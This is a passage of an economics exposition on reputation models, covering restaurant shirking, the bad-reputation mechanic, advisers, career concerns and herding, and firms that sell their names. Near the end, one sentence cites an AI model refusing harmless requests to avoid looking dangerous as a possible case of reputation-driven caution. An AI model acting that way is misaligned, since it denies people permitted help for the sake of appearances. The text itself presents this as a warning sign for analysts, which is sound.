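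One evening of low effort earns the restaurant an extra 1 and raises the chance of a bad meal by 1/3. Shirking is therefore profitable unless a bad meal would reduce later earnings by at least 3. If the restaurant's reputation is 99%, one bad meal lowers it only to 98%, even if customers think that a normal restaurant never works hard. Customers would switch to the cheap product only after seven bad meals in a row. A more patient restaurant has more to lose, so its reputation must be higher before it starts to shirk.

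The restaurant could still secure an average close to 2 by working hard every evening, but Mailath points out that it earns more by shirking occasionally while customers trust it.

### Tracing the decline

Mailath notes that economists don't understand the detailed structure of equilibria even in this simple game. Still, Bayes' rule gives the path of the reputation for any assumed conduct. Suppose a normal restaurant with a reputation of 90% works hard on half its evenings, as customers correctly expect of a normal restaurant. A good meal raises its reputation to 92.3% and a bad one lowers it to 85.7%. Half its meals are good, so its reputation falls to 89% on average.

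The table continues this calculation, assuming that good meals occur exactly as often as expected. The last column uses a clearer record, in which high effort produces a good meal 90% of the time and low effort does so 10% of the time.

| Meals served | Shirks half the time | Shirks one evening in ten | Shirks one evening in ten, clearer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 2% | 88% | 32% |
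| 500 | under 0.1% | 72% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 43% | under 0.1% |
| 2,000 | under 0.1% | 6% | under 0.1% |

The clearer record exposes occasional shirking about twelve times faster. It also makes each lapse more damaging to the restaurant, so the restaurant has less reason to shirk.

A normal restaurant would rarely reach 90% if it started much lower, because customers who correctly anticipate its conduct are seldom fooled that badly. From a prior of 1%, the chance of ever reaching 90% is at most 1 in 891. The restaurant's early earnings come mostly from customers who expect even a normal restaurant to work hard for now.

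### Why this doesn't contradict the payoff bound

Levine and Fudenberg fix the prior and ask how patient the player must be, whereas Cripps and colleagues also fix the player's patience and study play far into the future. Suppose the restaurant earns 2 on each of its first 3,000 evenings and 1 on every evening after that. With a discount factor of 0.999, the first 3,000 evenings carry 95% of the weight, so its discounted average payoff is still 1.95.

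The guarantee also weakens as the reputation falls. Once customers know that this restaurant is normal, its average payoff can be at most 1. With a discount factor of 0.999, Gossner's formula guarantees it more than 1 until its reputation drops below about one in two trillion. A restaurant that starts at 1% and shirks one evening in ten would typically take about 9,600 meals to fall that far. With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula guarantees no more than 1 once the reputation is below 6%.

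No equilibrium can postpone the discovery of a normal player's type indefinitely. Mailath reports this result from *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), a follow-up by the same three economists. For any small ε, there is a date, the same for all equilibria, after which a normal player's reputation stays below ε with probability at least 1 − ε.

The distant future matters little to the restaurant but a great deal to the customers who arrive then. Cripps and colleagues add that analysts often observe a relationship already under way without knowing how old it is. By the time they observe it, the payoff bound may no longer guarantee anything.

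### Observers who expect too much

So far, customers have known how often a committed restaurant serves a good meal. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, lets them be slightly wrong about this. If they expect more good meals from a committed restaurant than even constant high effort can produce, a very patient normal restaurant earns no more than it could if everyone knew it was normal. This is true however small the error is.

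Suppose customers think a committed restaurant serves good meals 70% of the time, when the true figure is 66.7%. They also expect a normal restaurant to work hard. Even if the normal restaurant never shirks, its record then fits their idea of a normal restaurant better than their idea of a committed one. Its reputation falls about as fast as that of the restaurant in the table that shirks one evening in ten.

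The damage depends on how noisy the record is. The most Mailath's restaurant can earn falls from about 2 to 1, but with the clearer record the maximum is 1.875. Vong's result also concerns the limit as the firm becomes extremely patient. A tiny error takes so long to mislead customers that it may hardly matter to a less patient firm.

A mistake does much less harm if the player can still produce the signals customers expect. Suppose the commitment type works hard three times in four, and customers expect slightly more good meals from it than it produces. The normal restaurant can match their expectation by working hard a little more often, and a patient one still benefits from a reputation for doing so.

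### When the player may change unseen

Many old firms still seem to care about their reputations. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing doubt about a player's type. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson study one such source of doubt, where a new player sometimes takes over without the observers noticing.

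Suppose that in each period a newcomer replaces the player with probability ρ, and that each newcomer is the commitment type with the original probability μ. The player's reputation then never falls below ρμ, because even after a terrible record, a committed newcomer may have just replaced the old player.

Wolitzky summarises the result. After any record that can arise in equilibrium, the player's expected payoff obeys the same bound as at the start of a game with prior ρμ, which is approximately

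u* − c(1 − δ) × |log(ρμ)|.

Here u* is the commitment payoff and c is a constant that depends on the payoffs and the noise. For Mailath's restaurant, c is about 35. If δ is 0.999, μ is 1% and ρ is one in a thousand, the restaurant can expect a payoff of at least about 1.6 at any point in its history, compared with 1 once customers are sure it is normal. If replacements are a thousand times rarer, the bound is still about 1.35. But at δ = 0.99, the bound is too low to be useful.

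When the player is replaced often, past conduct reveals little about the present player. If the player changes in 30% of periods, even a perfect record can't raise the reputation above about 70%. Ekmekci and colleagues therefore let the replacement probability ρ shrink as the player becomes more patient, though not too fast. They show that the payoff then approaches the commitment payoff if observers consider enough types possible, and that very frequent play satisfies the conditions on ρ and patience.

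### When observers have short memories

Doubt also returns if observers forget. Wolitzky describes a 2014 model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which each short-run player sees only what the long-run player did in the last K periods. The short-run player chooses how much to trust the long-run player, who gains more from exploiting someone who trusts more. The commitment type never exploits anyone.

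After a player exploits a partner, everyone who can see the exploitation knows that the player is opportunistic. Partners still trust the player a little, and their trust grows with each period that passes without another exploitation, just fast enough to keep the player indifferent between exploiting now and waiting for a more trusting partner. After K periods without an exploitation, partners can no longer see the last one. The player then looks as though it might be committed, exploits its partner as much as it can, and the cycle starts again.

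A clean record can still be informative. Suppose 10% of players are committed, and observers see a player's last nine periods but don't know how long the player has been active. An opportunist who exploits only when its record is clean has a clean record in one period out of ten, so a clean record raises a player's reputation from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53%. If observers saw only the last period, the opportunist would have a clean record half the time, and a clean record would raise the reputation only to 18%.

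Forgetting can also destroy the incentive to behave well. Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, study people who each have two partners, one when young and one when old. Anyone who cheats a cooperative partner when young gets a mark that the next partner sees. Honest people cooperate with unmarked partners but not with marked ones. The rest cooperate when young only to avoid a mark.

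Suppose 40% of people are honest, and cheating a cooperative partner yields a payoff of 1.5, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. In Li and Lukyanov's model, young people who aren't honest then cooperate with an unmarked partner 41% of the time. This falls to 17% if one mark in ten disappears before the next partner can see it. If one in six disappears, they never cooperate.

### When observers can dismiss the player

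Voters can replace an incumbent they distrust, and boards can fire a chief executive. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) ask in *Replacement and Reputation* whether this power ensures good conduct in the long run. In each period, a short-run voter sees the incumbent's record of performance, which is a noisy signal of effort, and either keeps him or draws a new politician from a large pool. A dismissed politician never returns. Some politicians are good types who always work hard, and the rest are opportunists who value office but dislike effort.

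The outcome depends on whether the prospect of re-election could make an opportunist work hard in every period. With two signals that are each correct with probability p, it could if

δ ≥ κ / (p − (1 − p)(1 − κ)),

where κ is the cost of effort as a share of the benefit of office. If κ is 0.3, a discount factor of 0.45 is enough when performance reflects effort 80% of the time, but at 60% the politician needs a discount factor of about 0.94. If κ is 0.5 and performance is only 60% accurate, no amount of patience is enough.

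| | Effort in every period | Effort in every period after some date |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives can be strong enough | in some equilibria | in some equilibria, but not all |
| Incentives are too weak | in no equilibrium | in all equilibria |

Weak incentives guarantee a good outcome in the end because they let voters select good politicians. An opportunist's record eventually reveals his type, much as in the theorem of Cripps and colleagues, and voters dismiss him. They also know that a newcomer may shirk, so they always keep an incumbent whose reputation is high enough. A good politician has some chance of reaching that level and never falling below it again. If the level is 50%, for example, a good politician with a reputation of 90% has at most a 1 in 9 chance of ever dropping below it. Voters keep drawing new politicians until a good one stays permanently.

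When incentives can be strong, voters may expect a newcomer to work harder than an incumbent with a good reputation, and so dismiss the incumbent. In one such equilibrium, a politician who performs well at first loses office at his first failure. Even good politicians occasionally fail, so voters eventually dismiss all of them, often for a newcomer who shirks. Kartik and colleagues suggest that a habit of replacing officials can become self-fulfilling in this way.

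The guarantee may take a very long time to come true. If only 1% of politicians are good, voters will go through 100 on average before they even draw one, and in the meantime newcomers will almost certainly shirk if dismissal does little harm. Selection also needs some good politicians in the pool, because without them there is always an equilibrium in which every incumbent shirks. Retirement makes the good outcome temporary, but if retirements are rare enough, good politicians still hold office nearly all the time. Kartik and colleagues don't know whether the guarantee survives when a single voter plans ahead.

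### What to check in practice

How much evidence a long record contains depends on how noisy it is. An analyst can pick the kind of cheating that would matter and work out how many observations it would take to expose it. If Mailath's restaurant shirks one evening in ten, it typically takes about 1,200 meals before its record is 20 times more likely under that rate of shirking than under constant effort. With the clearer record, about 100 meals are enough. The analyst can also check whether observers judge the player by a standard that a committed player could meet.

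If observers look back only a fixed time, the date of the last known lapse matters. In Liu and Skrzypacz's cycle, an opportunist is most dangerous just after that lapse becomes too old for observers to see, when its record looks best. Older records are therefore useful to an analyst who has them, even if nobody else uses them.

If there is a 5% chance each year that new management or an updated AI model takes over a name, the chance that the same player is still there after ten years is about 60%. Recent conduct therefore deserves more weight than old conduct. When others suspect a change, a player with a bad record also has some chance of a fresh start, and so has a reason to begin behaving well.

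## When fear of looking bad destroys value

A player's concern for its reputation can leave everyone worse off, including the player. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows this with a car mechanic who wants exactly what his customers want.

### A mechanic nobody hires

In each period a new customer has a car that needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability. Only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the customer gains 1 from the right repair, loses 2 from the wrong one, and gets 0 if she doesn't hire him. A well-meaning mechanic, who is the normal type here, has the same payoffs as his customer. A bad mechanic, the commitment type, always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs he has done but not which repairs the cars needed.

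With only one customer, there is no problem. A well-meaning mechanic does the right repair, which is worth 1 to the customer. A bad mechanic does the right repair half the time, so hiring him is worth −1/2 on average. If μ is the probability that the mechanic is bad, hiring him is worth (1 − μ) − μ/2, so she hires him as long as μ is at most 2/3. At μ = 10%, she expects to gain 0.85.

Now suppose customers keep coming. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine and an honest-acting one does so half the time, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad, while a single tune-up proves that he isn't. If the probability that he is bad is already above 1/2, the odds are above 1 to 1, and one more replacement takes them above 2 to 1, which is a probability above 2/3. Customers then stay away for good, because a mechanic without customers can't improve his record.

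A well-meaning mechanic at this point will therefore do a tune-up even if the car needs an engine. The customer foresees that each type of mechanic will do only one kind of repair and be right half the time, so she expects to lose 1/2 and stays away. So customers refuse to hire him whenever the probability that he is bad is above 1/2, not just above 2/3. But then replacing an engine ends his business whenever that probability is above 1/3, and the same argument lowers the limit to 1/3, then to 1/5, 1/9 and on towards zero.

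The table shows a mechanic who starts at 10%. The last column gives the limit that rules out hiring him at each stage, and the argument starts at the bottom row and moves up.

| Engines replaced, with no tune-ups | Probability that he is bad | Limit for hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 2/3 |
| 4 | 64% | 1/2 |
| 3 | 47% | 1/3 |
| 2 | 31% | 1/5 |
| 1 | 18% | 1/9 |
| 0 | 10% | 1/17 |

A mechanic who acted honestly would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting five cars in a row that needed new engines. Yet the fear of such a record prevents all trade, including with the first customer.

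### Patience and mixed strategies

The argument holds only if the mechanic is fairly patient. An unneeded tune-up earns him −2 now and, if customers then always hire him, 1 in every later period. An honest replacement that ends the business earns him 1 now and nothing later. He therefore prefers the tune-up if δ is above 3/4. *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024) derives a general formula for any gain and loss, which gives the same threshold here.

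The doubling of the odds also assumes that a well-meaning mechanic always acts honestly until the critical moment. He might instead do the wrong repair some of the time, which could make a replacement weaker evidence that he is bad. Wolitzky's version of the proof allows for this. Customers hire only if they expect the right repair at least two-thirds of the time, which requires them to expect a replacement at most five-sixths of the time. Each replacement therefore multiplies the probability that he is bad by at least 6/5. Just below the highest such probability at which anyone would hire him, one replacement ends the business, so he avoids replacements and nobody should hire him there either. The argument still works when he randomises, but it takes more steps. Wolitzky notes that the result also holds if the bad mechanic chooses freely but profits from replacing engines.

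A more questionable assumption is that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved he is well-meaning. Without this assumption, there are equilibria in which he gets some work. But if an honest replacement would end his business, he will do it only if proving himself would have earned him little. With δ = 0.99, his average payoff after proving himself could be at most 0.03, compared with 1 if everybody hired him. Sperisen (2015) explains in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games* that Ely and Välimäki find it implausible that customers would so rarely hire someone they know to be good.

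Even these equilibria are poor for a patient mechanic. An unneeded tune-up earns him 3 less than an honest replacement, so a customer can rely on honest work only if a tune-up improves the mechanic's prospects by at most 3. Half the cars need a tune-up anyway, so each stage of the record adds at most 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 periods' worth of earnings. Starting from 10%, there are at most 11 stages, which limits his average payoff to 2.5(1 − δ¹¹). This is 0.26 at δ = 0.99 and 0.03 at δ = 0.999. More patience therefore brings his best possible payoff closer to zero, whereas in Levine and Fudenberg's theorem it raises the payoff the player is guaranteed.

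### Which games have this problem

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, extend the result to a wider class of games. Their main conditions are:

1. Customers can refuse to deal with the player, and a refusal hides what the player would have done.
2. Customers deal with the player only if they think a helpful act is likely enough.
3. Every helpful act that the player could be induced to take sometimes produces a signal that is more typical of a bad type.
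4. For each such act, the player has an alternative that makes those signals rarer and all other signals more common.
5. Losing the customers is the worst that can happen to the player.
6. Types that are bound to act helpfully are rare enough.

Every helpful act has the weakness described in the third and fourth conditions, so a player can fully protect its record only by being unhelpful. A very patient player then earns about as much as it would if nobody dealt with it.

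Reputation works better when the good type can set itself apart by doing more of what customers want. For example, a restaurant that worries about seeming lazy works harder, and its customers get better food. The mechanic game is also worse than the purchase game described earlier, which has better equilibria alongside a bad one. In the mechanic game, every equilibrium is bad for a patient mechanic.

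Ely and colleagues suggest that the same problem could affect doctors, stockbrokers and countries deciding whether to ask the International Monetary Fund for help. They also describe a teacher whose students see past evaluations before deciding whether to take the class. A bad teacher teaches poorly and manipulates the evaluations so that they are always good. Good teaching with honest evaluations usually gets good results. A long run of good evaluations is therefore suspicious, and a good teacher can dispel the suspicion by teaching badly and getting a few complaints. Students foresee this and avoid the class.

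### Advice that protects the adviser

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) applies a similar idea to advice. In it, a social scientist who isn't racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she tells a policy maker so, he will think she is more likely to be racist and discount her advice on other matters. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgement. This can happen even if she cares about her reputation only because it affects whether the policy maker will listen to her later.

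In Morris's model, an adviser reports twice on which of two equally likely states is true, and the decision maker learns the truth after each decision. A good adviser shares the decision maker's aims. A biased adviser always wants the decision maker to lean towards the same state. Morris mentions a financial adviser who may always recommend buying a stock because he is trying to get rid of a surplus.

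Suppose the adviser's information is right 80% of the time, investors think there is a 90% chance that she is good, and biased advisers always say "buy". If good advisers report honestly, a correct "buy" still lowers her reputation from 90% to 88%, and an incorrect one lowers it to 64%. Advice not to buy raises it to 100%, correct or not.

This temptation grows as later decisions matter more. With Morris's payoffs, in which the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the ideal, the good adviser in this example starts to hide good news only if the second decision matters about 85 times as much as the first. If investors think half of all advisers are biased, 12 times is enough. An adviser who expects to be consulted for decades might face such a ratio, but one with only a few decisions ahead would not.

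Morris proves that if an adviser cares enough about being believed later, the first report contains no information. The more good advisers avoid saying "buy", the more likely it is that anyone who says it is biased, until even biased advisers gain nothing by saying it.

Fear for her reputation also makes a biased adviser's reports less biased, and an adviser's early reports may help investors find out whether she is biased. Either benefit can outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on the model's parameters, so Morris doesn't conclude that investors should ignore an adviser's record.

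### Remedies

A customer who expects to return may gain from testing the mechanic. Suppose she thinks there is a 64% chance that he is bad and expects a well-meaning mechanic to do a tune-up whatever the car needs. A one-time customer would stay away. A returning customer would lose 1/2 on average at the first visit but have a 36% chance of finding a mechanic she can trust from then on, so she would hire him if her discount factor is above about 0.58. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone cares about the long run. Customers who have no choice of mechanic could help in a similar way, because he can keep adding to his record by serving them after others have left.

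Another possible remedy is a commitment type that always does the right repair. If customers think at least a third of mechanics are like this, they hire regardless of what the well-meaning ones do. A well-meaning mechanic can then do a tune-up for his first customer, which proves he isn't bad, and earn nearly 1 on average. But a small chance of such a type helps little, because a mechanic close to losing his business still wants to show that he isn't bad. Under Ely and colleagues' condition, if one in a million mechanics is bad, trade still collapses for a very patient mechanic even when those who always do the right repair are seven times as common as bad ones.

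The mechanic could also give his first customers money. In this example, a gift worth more than 1/2 makes hiring him worthwhile whichever repair he does. Ely and colleagues show that such gifts solve the problem if the bad type never gives them, but that a gift too small to attract customers changes nothing. A bad mechanic who could choose freely might copy the gift, which would make it weaker evidence that a mechanic is good.

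Outside checks deal with the cause more directly. If customers learned for certain what each car had needed, a warranted replacement would no longer count against the mechanic, because both types replace an engine that needs it. But Ely and colleagues find that the bad result persists when customers see reports on past repairs that are very accurate but not perfect. If the reports are right 99% of the time, a replacement followed by a good report raises the odds that the mechanic is bad by 1% instead of doubling them. Customers can still reason backwards, but for a mechanic who starts with a 10% chance of being bad, they would have to start from a record of 288 replacements in a row. Real customers are unlikely to reason this way, so an accurate check is probably a better remedy than the theorem implies. Ely and colleagues take a similar view of cases where customers see the player's action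 almost perfectly, because for any fixed discount factor, their limit on the player's payoff then becomes too loose to matter.

Limiting what customers see to recent periods also removes the mechanic's fear of a bad record. Sperisen shows that if they see only the last few periods (at most four in the example), the mechanic can work honestly and everyone hires him. However, customers then never use the record to avoid a bad mechanic. If they see at least 64 periods, trade collapses for a sufficiently patient mechanic, as it does with full records, because customers who see that nobody has hired him infer that his earlier record was bad.

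Word of mouth can do better than either. In Sperisen's model, customers hear about the last repair with some probability and about older repairs with lower probability. If each customer tells an average of at most 0.5 future customers about her experience, the mechanic does the right repair every time. Some customers still hear enough to avoid a bad mechanic.

Finally, customers could punish excessive caution. Ely and colleagues construct a game in which the evasive act sometimes produces its own signal, and customers respond to that signal in a way that hurts the player more than their leaving would. A patient player then prefers to act helpfully and risk looking bad. Such punishment can't help the mechanic, because customers can't tell an unneeded tune-up from a needed one.

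### The sign to look for

The warning sign is a harmless-looking act that improves the player's record without helping the client. An analyst may not be able to detect this from the record alone. The analyst also needs to know how often the suspicious-looking act is warranted, and should worry when a player takes it much less often than that. For example, if half of all cars need a new engine, an honest mechanic would do ten tune-ups in a row only about once in a thousand times, though that record looks reassuring. An AI model that refuses harmless requests to avoid looking dangerous is a possible case.

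An analyst can also check whether clients punish unwelcome verdicts. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* examined vehicle emission inspections in California and found that customers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. An inspector who wants repeat business therefore has a reason to pass cars that should fail. This pressure comes from customers who want a pass rather than from a fear of looking dishonest, but both give the inspector a reason to choose a verdict for its effect on business. An analyst can test for both problems by comparing the player's decisions in cases that future clients will see with its decisions in similar cases that they won't.

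## Reputation for ability and career concerns

The reputations described so far concern what a player is willing to do, but someone who hires a manager or picks an investment fund also wants to know how able the manager is. This gives managers an incentive, which economists call career concerns, to work hard now so that future employers will think well of their ability.

A chain store knows its own type and can imitate another. In the standard model of career concerns, nobody knows the worker's ability, including the worker, so she isn't pretending to be a type she knows she is not. (In other models, a competent firm knows its own skill and works hard to separate itself from incompetent ones.)

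### How doubt about ability produces effort

Bengt Holmström published the standard model in 1982 and again in 1999, as *Managerial Incentive Problems*. A worker's output in each period is the sum of her ability, her effort and random noise, and employers see only the total. They compete for her, so at the start of each period she receives a wage equal to the output they expect. Her effort cannot change that wage, so her only reason to work is to raise her later wages.

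After each period, employers subtract the effort they expected from the worker's output and treat the rest as a noisy measure of her ability. They average this measure with their earlier estimate, weighting each by its precision, the inverse of its variance. If the initial estimate is as precise as a single measure, the first output has a weight of 1/2 in the next estimate. After two periods, each output has a weight of 1/3.

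Suppose she works for three periods, doesn't discount the future, and bears a cost of e²/2 for effort e, so her marginal cost of effort is e. In the first period, a unit of effort raises the second wage by 1/2 and the third by 1/3, so she chooses 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. In the second period, it raises only the third wage, so she chooses 1/3. In the third, she chooses 0. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, points out that Holmström's printed formula starts the sum one period too early. In this example, the printed formula would wrongly give an effort of 1/3 in the last period.

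A unit of effort adds 1 to output, so the efficient effort is 1 in every period. This worker always does less than that, but her initial effort would be 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or 1.08, in a four-period career and 1.93 in a ten-period career. Career concerns can therefore make people work too hard when they are young and too little when they are old.

### Signal jamming

Economists call the worker's behavior signal jamming, because her effort interferes with a signal of her ability. Suppose employers first estimate her ability at 10. They expect effort of 0.83 and pay her 10.83. If she produces 12, they subtract 0.83, get a reading of 11.17, and raise their estimate to 10.58. She doesn't fool them, because they forecast her effort correctly.

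She still does better by making the effort. If she made none in the first period, employers would still subtract 0.83 from her output for the effort they expected, and they would mistake the missing effort for lower ability. Her next two wages would fall by 0.42 and 0.28 on average, while she would save only 0.35 in effort.

### What strengthens or weakens the incentive

The same calculation gives her effort when the record is noisier or her ability changes:

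| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Variance of the noise doubles | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ability drifts | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 |

When output is noisier, employers give it less weight, so the worker gains less by raising it. An independent test of her ability, as precise as one period's output in the original case, would reduce her effort by exactly as much as doubling the noise would. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, show more generally that extra information about talent alone tends to weaken the incentive to exert effort, while information about luck tends to strengthen it because employers can then learn more from output.

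In the last row, her ability changes by a random amount after each period, with the same variance as the noise. Old results lose their relevance, which lowers her effort in the first period. But employers also remain unsure about her, which raises it in the second. In an endless career with fixed ability, effort fades to zero as employers become certain. With drift it settles at

δw / (1 − δ(1 − w)),

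where w is the weight of the latest output in the next estimate. If δ is 0.9, this is 0.85 for the drift in the table and 0.46 if the variance of the drift is a hundred times smaller. Drift renews doubt about ability much as unseen replacements renew doubt about a player's type.

The result also depends on effort and talent adding to output separately. Dewatripont and colleagues note that if they are complements, so that effort is more productive for talented people, there can be several equilibria. Suppose output is talent multiplied by effort, plus noise, and the next wage equals estimated talent. If employers expect no effort, they attribute any output to luck, so the worker has no reason to make an effort. If they expect effort, they can learn about talent from output, so she has a reason to work. When talent averages 2 and both talent and noise have a variance of 1, efforts of 0 and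 1 are both equilibria. Two equally talented workforces could therefore behave quite differently because employers expect different things of them.

More detailed records don't always produce more effort. In an example from Dewatripont and colleagues, students have a talent of 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and hard work adds 1 to the grade. If employers see grades, hard work raises their estimate of a student's talent by 1 in only one case out of three, an average gain of 1/3. If employers see only whether the grade was at least 1, and they expect everyone to work, they estimate talent at the average of 2 after a pass and at 0 after a fail. A student who shirks fails one time in three, so the average gain from hard work is 2/3. The example depends on talent being so unevenly spread. With smoother distributions, such as the normal, full grades produce more effort.

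### When looking able conflicts with being useful

Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm an employer, depending on how well the worker's interest in her future value matches the firm's interest in profit. One harmful effect is reputational herding, in which people copy others to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy a decision even when they have good private information against it.

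Suppose managers A and B decide in turn whether to invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Half of all managers are smart and read the project correctly 90% of the time. The rest are right half the time, and nobody knows who is who. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, smart managers tend to see the same evidence. Take the extreme case in which they always do, and suppose observers take B's decision as an honest report of what she saw. Once everybody knows how good the project was, the probability that B is smart is:

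| | B was right | B was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B agreed with A | 66% | 33% |
| B disagreed with A | 60% | 7% |

If A invests and B has seen bad news, the two signals cancel out and B thinks the project has an even chance of success. Her reputation will average about 50% if she follows A and 33% if she doesn't, so she follows. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) describes the motive as "share the blame". Observers who understand this learn nothing about B from her decision.

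Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required smart managers to make similar mistakes. In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this is true only in a special case of the model, such as when the project has exactly even chances. Suppose the managers' evidence is independent and the project has a 60% chance of being good. After manager A invests, the chance rises to 78%, and bad news for manager B brings it back to 60%. Investing is still more likely than not to make B look right, so she invests regardless of her own evidence. If a good project earns 1 and a bad one loses 2, investing on bad news loses her investors 0.2 on average.

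In a 1996 model by Prendergast and Stole, managers know how good their information is. Young managers act too boldly to seem well informed, while older ones change their decisions too little, because a big change would suggest that their earlier information was poor.

Workers may also favor what observers measure over what is useful. Dewatripont and colleagues describe a machine operator who likes to work up to a point, which benefits her employer. If observers see only the machine's condition, she works less than she would like so that they will attribute the lack of wear to her skill. She would work more if nothing were recorded. Their companion paper, *The economics of career concerns, part II*, finds that government officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions, especially if outsiders are unsure which ones.

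Fund managers face a similar choice between quick and lasting returns. *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options* estimates that short-term strategies pay a new manager $0.09 million a quarter and long-term ones $0.57 million. But the short-term strategies also give the manager a chance of future growth worth about $4.9 million.

### Evidence from fund managers and forecasters

If career concerns matter, they should most affect people whose ability observers know little about. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1999) tested this on 453 managers who ran American stock funds between 1992 and 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if he left his fund and then either managed no fund or managed less money. Managers were terminated in 15.5% of the 1,320 yearly observations.

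A return ten percentage points below the average manager's raised the risk of termination by about 7 percentage points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 for one ten years younger. Young managers also had little to gain from taking chances. Among those under 45, each point of return below the market raised the risk of termination by about 1.7 points, while each point above the market lowered it by only 0.3.

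Chevalier and Ellison also found that young managers with unusual portfolios were more likely to lose their jobs than those with similar returns and more typical portfolios. They measured how far each fund's mix of industries differed from that of similar funds. For a 35-year-old who trailed the market, a mix one standard deviation more unusual raised the risk of termination by 4.5 percentage points. For a 35-year-old who beat the market, the estimated increase was 2 points, which could be due to chance. Consistent with these risks, managers ten years younger than average held a mix of industries about 11% closer to the norm.

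These results fit herding better than Prendergast and Stole's prediction that young managers will be bold. Chevalier and Ellison suggest this is because young fund managers probably don't yet know how good they are. But their data can't show that employers were learning about skill, since older managers may simply be harder to remove and companies may fire managers to please customers. Replacing a manager after a bad year seemed to cut the resulting outflow of customers' money by about half.

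Studies of forecasters show a similar pattern. Chevalier and Ellison cite Lamont's finding that economic forecasters from 1971 to 1989 moved further from the consensus as they aged. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold forecasts that were no less accurate.

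Age is only a rough measure of reputation, because older people differ in other ways too. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* better isolates the effect of reputation by comparing analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the award. The results fit its prediction that a higher reputation makes people less likely to follow the herd.

A successful career is imperfect evidence of skill, because employers reward more than accuracy. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones had better careers. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, when the analyst's own firm had sold the shares to investors. Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche (2014), in *Performance Isn’t Everything*, found that female fund managers were less likely to be promoted than men with similar records.

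### Will or skill?

After a failure, an analyst can ask whether observers doubt the player's will or its skill. If they doubt its will, it matters most whether the player chose to fail. In Kreps and Wilson's game, a single accommodation destroys the incumbent's reputation, however many times it has fought before, and competitors then enter. If observers doubt the player's skill, they lower their estimate of it less when the player has a longer record. In Holmström's original case, after ten periods, one output that is 1 unit below expectations lowers the estimate by only 1/12 of a unit. The worker's pay falls a little, and good results can raise it again.

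If it is unclear whether observers doubt a player's skill or its will after a failure, one test is which excuse would reassure them. Proof of bad luck addresses both doubts. Proof that the player tried as hard as it could addresses doubts about its will but makes its skill look worse, since the result was poor despite the effort. A larger penalty for failure should reassure observers who doubt the player's will, but it does little for those who think the player can't do the task. The player's own explanation is weak evidence, because it may plead incompetence when bad faith is punished more harshly than incompetence.

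Investors may penalise an unusual portfolio because they take it as a sign of poor judgement, or because they feel that the manager has broken a promise about how he would invest. Jeff Vinik's departure from Fidelity's Magellan fund in 1996 looks like an example of the second. The press had criticised him for concentrating on technology stocks and then moving into cash and bonds. He trailed the market by six points that year, but his overall record was outstanding, and *The New York Times* wrote that the trouble was "not his underperformance, but how he did it". When he opened a hedge fund that November, an expert quoted in the newspaper still counted him among managers "with great reputations".

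## Reputations that belong to names and organisations

Jeff Vinik took his record with him to his new hedge fund, but a firm's record stays with its name when the people who earned it leave. Anyone who relies on a firm's record therefore also has to find out who now operates under that name.

### Why a departing owner may still behave well

A seller who is about to retire has no later customers to lose, but she still has a reason to protect her reputation if she can sell the firm's name. In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, Kreps (1990) describes owners who each buy the name, run the firm for one period and sell the name to the next owner. Customers trust the name as long as nobody has cheated under it. An honest owner gets back the price she paid, but an owner who cheats does not, because her cheating makes the name worthless.

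Suppose an owner with a trusted name earns 1 by honest work and 2 by cheating, and an owner without one earns nothing. If the name sells for p one period later, but is worthless after cheating, the owner stays honest if 1 + δp is at least 2, so p must be at least 1/δ. The next owner is willing to buy if 1 + δp is at least p, so p can be at most 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, any price between 1.11 and 10 keeps every owner honest. A price can meet both conditions only if δ is at least 1/2. A single owner who lived forever and would lose the name by cheating would stay honest under the same condition, so a series of short-lived owners can behave like one long-run player.

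The name's price depends entirely on what people expect. If each owner expects the next one to pay nothing for it, the name is worthless and she cheats. Kreps's firm has no hidden type, so it has the kind of "reputation" that Mailath distinguished from models where observers learn about a player.

### Who buys a good name

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, added hidden types. Sellers differ in quality, and clients see a name's record but not whether the name has changed hands. In this setting there is always an active market for names.

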